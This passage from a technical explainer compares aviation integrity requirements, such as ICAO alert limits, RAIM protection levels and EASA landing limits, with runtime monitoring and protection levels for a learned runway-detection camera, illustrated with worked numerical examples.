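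The assumed distribution is a more serious weakness. If temperature causes all eight sensors to drift together, their errors no longer cancel. With a shared error that is equally likely to take any value between −1% and 1%, the average exceeds the tolerance 10% of the time, about three million times as often as with independent errors. Tests with independent noise would not reveal this. The distribution is irrelevant to attacks, because an attacker looks for the harmful pattern however rarely it would occur by chance.

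Each kind of error can have the treatment that suits it. The model clause allows up to 0.7% for drift, which the sensors may share, and 0.3% for scatter, which is independent. A combined requirement would demand that, for every permitted drift d:

P(|f(x + d + η) − y| ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − ε, where η is now the scatter alone

For the eight-reading average, the worst drift uses 0.7% of the 0.9% tolerance. If every scatter value up to 0.3% is equally likely, the total error exceeds the tolerance in about one of 4,000 draws. The estimator would therefore pass with ε at 0.1%, although it fails the pure worst-case requirement on every input. Faults and attacks belong with drift in the worst-case part because engineers can rarely give them a believable probability.

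## How does aviation limit the rare errors that a proportion permits?

Aviation rules also set a proportion for satellite navigation, requiring an aircraft's position error to stay within a stated limit 95% of the time. To control the errors in the other 5%, they add a wider error limit, a tiny permitted probability of exceeding it without a warning, and a deadline for the warning.

### The requirements for one approach

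The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes the figures in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. National authorities adopt them, as Sierra Leone did in SLCAA's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024). Amendment 95, applicable since 26 November 2026, concerns the definitions of area navigation, according to a summary from Fiji, CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026).

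The table shows ICAO's requirements for a Category I precision approach, in which the pilot follows the guidance down to about 200 ft (61 m) and must then see the runway to continue. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024), which describes Europe's system for correcting and monitoring GPS, includes these requirements. The European GNSS Service Centre's *EGNOS Safety of Life in force Reference Documents* lists this edition as current.

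| Requirement | Category I precision approach |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, 95% of the time | 16 m horizontally, 4 to 6 m vertically |
| Alert limit | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 35 m vertically |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |

The alert limit is the largest error the system may have without issuing an alert. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding this limit and the alert. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no alert arrives in time.

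Suppose a receiver is accurate to within 3 m on 95 of every 100 approaches and guides the aircraft 61 m too low on the other five. It meets the 95% requirement, but on those five approaches the aircraft would be at ground level when it should be at 200 ft. ICAO permits an unannounced error beyond the alert limit on one approach in five million, and this receiver would make such errors 250,000 times as often.

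Ordinary noise almost never causes such errors. If vertical errors followed a normal distribution and 95% were within 6 m, an error above 35 m would occur less than once in 10²⁹ approaches. The integrity requirement therefore mainly concerns faults, such as a jump in a satellite's clock, which a normal distribution fitted to everyday errors does not describe.

Where the vertical alert limit is above 10 m, ICAO sets out two further limits. Without a fault, the probability of a vertical error above 10 m must be below one in 10 million per approach. With a fault, the probability of an error above 15 m must be below one in 100,000, taking into account how often the fault occurs and how often the monitors miss it. Meeting even the strictest 95% figure, 4 m, doesn't guarantee the first limit. If each approach counts as one draw from a normal distribution, a system with 95% of errors within 4 m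 would exceed 10 m about once in a million approaches, which is ten times the limit.

A system could meet any integrity requirement by issuing alerts constantly, so ICAO also limits interruptions. The probability of losing the service during any 15 seconds may be at most 8 in a million, and the service must be available at least 99% of the time. The EGNOS service commitment matches ICAO's integrity requirement, but its limit for interruptions in the core of the service area is one in 10,000, about 12 times ICAO's. ICAO still allows approaches based on such a system if the local authorities deal with the consequences. Pilots can usually climb away if they lose guidance, but they may not notice if it is wrong.

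A car has less time to react. In the earlier braking example, an accurate estimate left the car with 1 m to spare at 10 m/s, so an alert would have to arrive within about 0.1 seconds.

### How can a receiver bound an error it cannot see?

An aircraft in flight can't compare its estimated position with the true one, so its receiver calculates a protection level. This is a bound that the position error exceeds with no more than the permitted probability, even if there is an undetected fault. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the aircraft can use the position. Otherwise the system is unavailable, even if the actual error is small.

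Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) calculates this bound using extra satellite measurements. A receiver needs the distances to four satellites to work out its position and clock error, so a fifth provides a check.

The same method works for a car with four independent instruments that each measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. Suppose their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the car uses the average of the four readings. The residual test measures how well the readings agree:

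sum of ((reading − average) / 0.1)²

Without a fault, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and exceeds 25.9 once in 100,000 times. Readings of 20.0, 20.1, 19.9 and 22.0 m average 20.5 m and give a sum of 302, so the car rejects them.

A smaller fault could pass the test. Suppose the integrity risk may be at most one in 100,000, and the engineer assigns half of it to faults and half to ordinary noise. If each instrument has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, about 4 in 10,000 sets of readings contain a fault. The test may therefore miss this share of faults:

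0.000005 / 0.0004 = 1.25%

A fault of 0.83 m in one instrument escapes the test 1.25% of the time, and larger faults escape less often. A fault of that size moves the average by a quarter as much, or 0.21 m. The engineer then adds an allowance for noise. The average has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and a normal error exceeds 4.57 standard deviations five times in a million, which gives 0.23 m. The protection level is the sum:

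0.21 + 0.23 = 0.44 m

With an alert limit of 0.5 m, the car can use the estimate. If the instruments' errors had a standard deviation of 0.12 m, the protection level would be 0.52 m, so the car would have to ignore the estimate even if it were exact.

The method fails if all the instruments are wrong in the same way. If each reads 2 m too long, the readings might be 22.0, 22.1, 21.9 and 22.0 m. The test sum is then only 2, so the readings pass easily. RAIM therefore requires a list of faults that are assumed to be possible, such as one faulty satellite at a time. Without such a list, the undetected error could be any size and no finite protection level would exist.

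### Average and adverse conditions in automatic landing

A position within its alert limit doesn't guarantee a safe landing, because wind and the aircraft's own behaviour also matter. EASA's certification specifications for all-weather operations, known as CS-AWO, therefore limit the probability of a bad touchdown. They do this in two ways:

- Average case: all the variables, such as wind, weight and the quality of the guidance signal, follow their expected distributions.
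- Limit case: one variable stays at its most adverse value while the others follow their distributions.

The long-established limits on the probability of touching down less than 60 m beyond the start of the runway are one in a million in the average case and one in 100,000 in the limit case. The same limits apply to landing with the outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a runway 45 m wide, where the 21 m point is 1.5 m from the edge.

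Checking the limit case can reveal a risk that is too high even when the average is acceptable. Suppose the strongest permitted crosswind occurs on 1% of landings. In that wind, the aircraft lands too far to one side once in 10,000 times, and in other conditions it never does. The average risk is one in a million, which is just acceptable. In the limit case, where the crosswind is always at its strongest, the risk is one in 10,000, ten times the limit of one in 100,000 for that case.

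This is less strict than a verifier's worst case and closer to the combined requirement for the eight-reading average, which set only drift to its worst value. It also keeps the number of tests manageable, because ten factors need only ten limit cases instead of a test for every combination. However, it can miss a failure that needs two adverse conditions together, such as low sun and a wet runway.

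Showing a risk of at most one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million landings without a failure, so manufacturers rely mainly on simulation and use flight tests to check the simulation. For a learned camera system, the simulation would also have to produce realistic images, which is harder than simulating wind.

### Checking a runway camera against the runway's shape

Two studies from Stanford University and an Airbus subsidiary have adapted RAIM to a camera that locates an aircraft relative to a runway. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four runway corners in an image. For each coordinate of each corner, the network also estimates the standard deviation σ of its own error. Training for such an output normally minimises this penalty:

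½ × (error / σ)² + ln σ

The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises one that is larger than necessary. The network therefore learns to give a larger σ for difficult images.

The network's estimates are calibrated if their errors are as large as it predicts, with about 68% within one σ, for example. On 1,261 validation images, the estimates were well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and the team suggests increasing each σ by about 20%. The formula printed in the study gives the second term twice its normal weight, which favours a σ about 30% too small. If the team trained the network with this formula, that could explain the overconfidence.

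The average error was 0.80 pixels for the version that the team tested in detail, and 0.50 for the best version. All versions processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

The monitor uses the known shape of the runway to calculate the aircraft pose that best fits the four corners the network predicted. It then works out where the corners should appear from that pose and measures the differences, or residuals, from the predicted positions. Four corners provide eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, which leaves two measurements for checking. In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No pose fits such a shape, so the residuals were large and the monitor could reject the image.

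To test this more widely, Valentin and colleagues introduced a 184 m error at the far end in all the validation images. The residuals of the unaltered predictions closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution, and the residuals with the error were clearly separate from them. This is good evidence that the monitor can detect one large, known type of error, but not that it can detect smaller ones. The printed algorithm reverses the final decision, so it rejects consistent measurements, although the text describes the test correctly.

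The test left out some difficulties of a real landing. The team cropped each image so that it contained the whole runway, which assumes that an earlier detector has worked perfectly. They also split the images at random, so the validation images probably include runways that also appear in the training images.

The overconfidence matters more for rare events than for everyday accuracy. Suppose an engineer sets the residual test to give one false alarm in 100,000 images. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, the test will give about one in 3,000. The validation set can't show whether the estimates hold for such rare errors, because a type of error that never appeared in its 1,261 images could still affect about one image in 400.

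### Protection levels for the runway camera

The first study could reject an image but could not say how large the error might be in an image that passed. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, added this bound. For each component of the pose, they use the same sum as in the four-instrument example:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

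Here σ is the standard deviation of that pose component, and k is the number of standard deviations that the noise budget requires. The fault part depends on λ, the size of the residual that a fault can cause and still go undetected at the permitted rate. The slope g is the pose error that a fault causes per unit of residual. The method calculates g for the most harmful direction of error in each corner and uses the largest value.

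The method assumes that each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others, and that all other errors follow a normal distribution. It allows an integrity risk of one in 100,000. With four corners, it can consider only one faulty corner at a time, because a pose calculation needs at least three good ones.

The results come from simulation, with a 3 km by 50 m runway and a noise level of one pixel. The table gives protection levels for the position along the runway.

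| Distance to the runway | Points located | Orientation | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | estimated | over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | known | under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | estimated | over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | estimated | about 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | estimated | under 26 m |

At 2 km, the protection levels for sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 m. They fell to about 2.5 m and 6 m when another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. Position along the runway is hardest to estimate because, from straight ahead, moving forward changes the image in nearly the same way as tilting the camera.

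With ICAO's horizontal alert limit of 40 m, the four-corner system would be unavailable in every case shown. The versions with 20 or 30 points would be available, but their integrity risk is 50 times ICAO's figure for a Category I approach. Under the same formulas, reducing the risk to ICAO's level would raise the four-corner protection levels by only about 17%. The increase is this small because the formulas assume a normal distribution, in which large errors quickly become extremely rare. If the real distribution has more large errors, the increase would be greater.

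ICAO's figure also applies to a whole approach, whereas the study's formula bounds the error of a single estimate. At 30 images per second, a 150-second approach contains 4,500 estimates. If their errors were independent, each estimate would have to meet a far stricter limit than the whole approach. If errors persisted from one image to the next, there would be fewer separate chances to fail, but each failure would last longer.

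If the real errors are 20% larger than the network's σ predicts, the allowance of 4.57 standard deviations covers only 3.8 of the real standard deviations. Ordinary noise would then exceed the allowance nearly 30 times as often as planned. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that anyone using these bounds in practice would have to check the calibration and establish an upper limit on the fault rate.

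### When the corners fail together

Satellites are separate machines with their own clocks, and operators monitor their faults. The Sierra Leone regulation, for instance, sets a limit of one in 100,000 per hour on the probability that a GPS satellite has a major range error without an alert within 10 seconds. The runway network has no such record of faults. Its fault rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the team leaves measuring it to future work. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent images without a fault.

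The assumption that the corners fail independently is even larger. All the corners come from one image and one network, so glare, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar runway could affect several at once. If faults are independent, two or more of the four corners fail in about 6 of every 100 million images, which is rare enough to ignore under the study's budget. But if a shadow causes errors at two corners in one of every 10,000 images, those images alone could use ten times the budget.

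The residual test can't detect wrong corners that still form a possible runway. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 300 m apart, and the network finds all four corners of the wrong one. The corners fit a real pose perfectly, so the residuals are small, but the estimated position is 300 m off. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor becomes less effective as the errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault if the errors are perfectly correlated.

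Correlation between errors also reduces the benefit of locating more points. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues' method can allow for correlation between the two coordinates of one point, but it treats separate points as independent. For a simple average of 30 errors, a correlation of 0.1 between them nearly doubles the standard deviation of that average compared with independent errors. Points along the same runway edge share blur and lighting, so the improvement from over 400 m to under 26 m is probably overstated.

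Satellite navigation has shared errors too, because solar activity can disturb the signals from many satellites at once. EGNOS measures these disturbances from ground stations and broadcasts corrections. A runway camera would need a similar outside reference. Satellite navigation could detect that the camera had identified the wrong runway, and an inertial sensor could supply the orientation. But a camera intended to work when satellite signals fail can't rely on them for integrity.

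### Requiring both

A verified rate and an integrity requirement would cover different weaknesses of the runway camera. A certificate doesn't depend on the corners failing independently, so it can rule out some of the errors shared between corners that the residual test would miss. The airplane keypoint network has certified bounds of this kind, but they don't include a list of faults or a budget for integrity risk.

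The integrity requirement applies to the images that the camera captures in service. A monitor can reject an inconsistent result whatever the cause, including glare, a software fault or a runway marking missing from the recordings. However, the protection level is valid only if the assumed faults and their probabilities are right.

The two figures can also support each other. Suppose a landing depends on one image, and a random sample shows that at least 99% of images have a certificate. If all the others led to dangerous errors, the monitor could miss only one in 50,000 of them:

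0.0000002 / 0.01 = 0.00002

With a verified rate of 99.9%, the monitor could miss one in 5,000. A higher verified rate therefore makes the monitor's task easier, but only for disturbances inside the perturbation set. The monitor alone must catch errors from any other cause.

An assessor could go further and verify the estimator and its monitor together. For each recorded image, the property would be:

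for every x′ in B(x), |f(x′) − y| ≤ alert limit, or the monitor rejects x′

An image would then pass even if perturbations caused large errors, as long as the monitor caught every such error. A monitor that rejected every image would score 100%, so the standard would also need to limit rejections, as ICAO's availability requirement does for satellite navigation.
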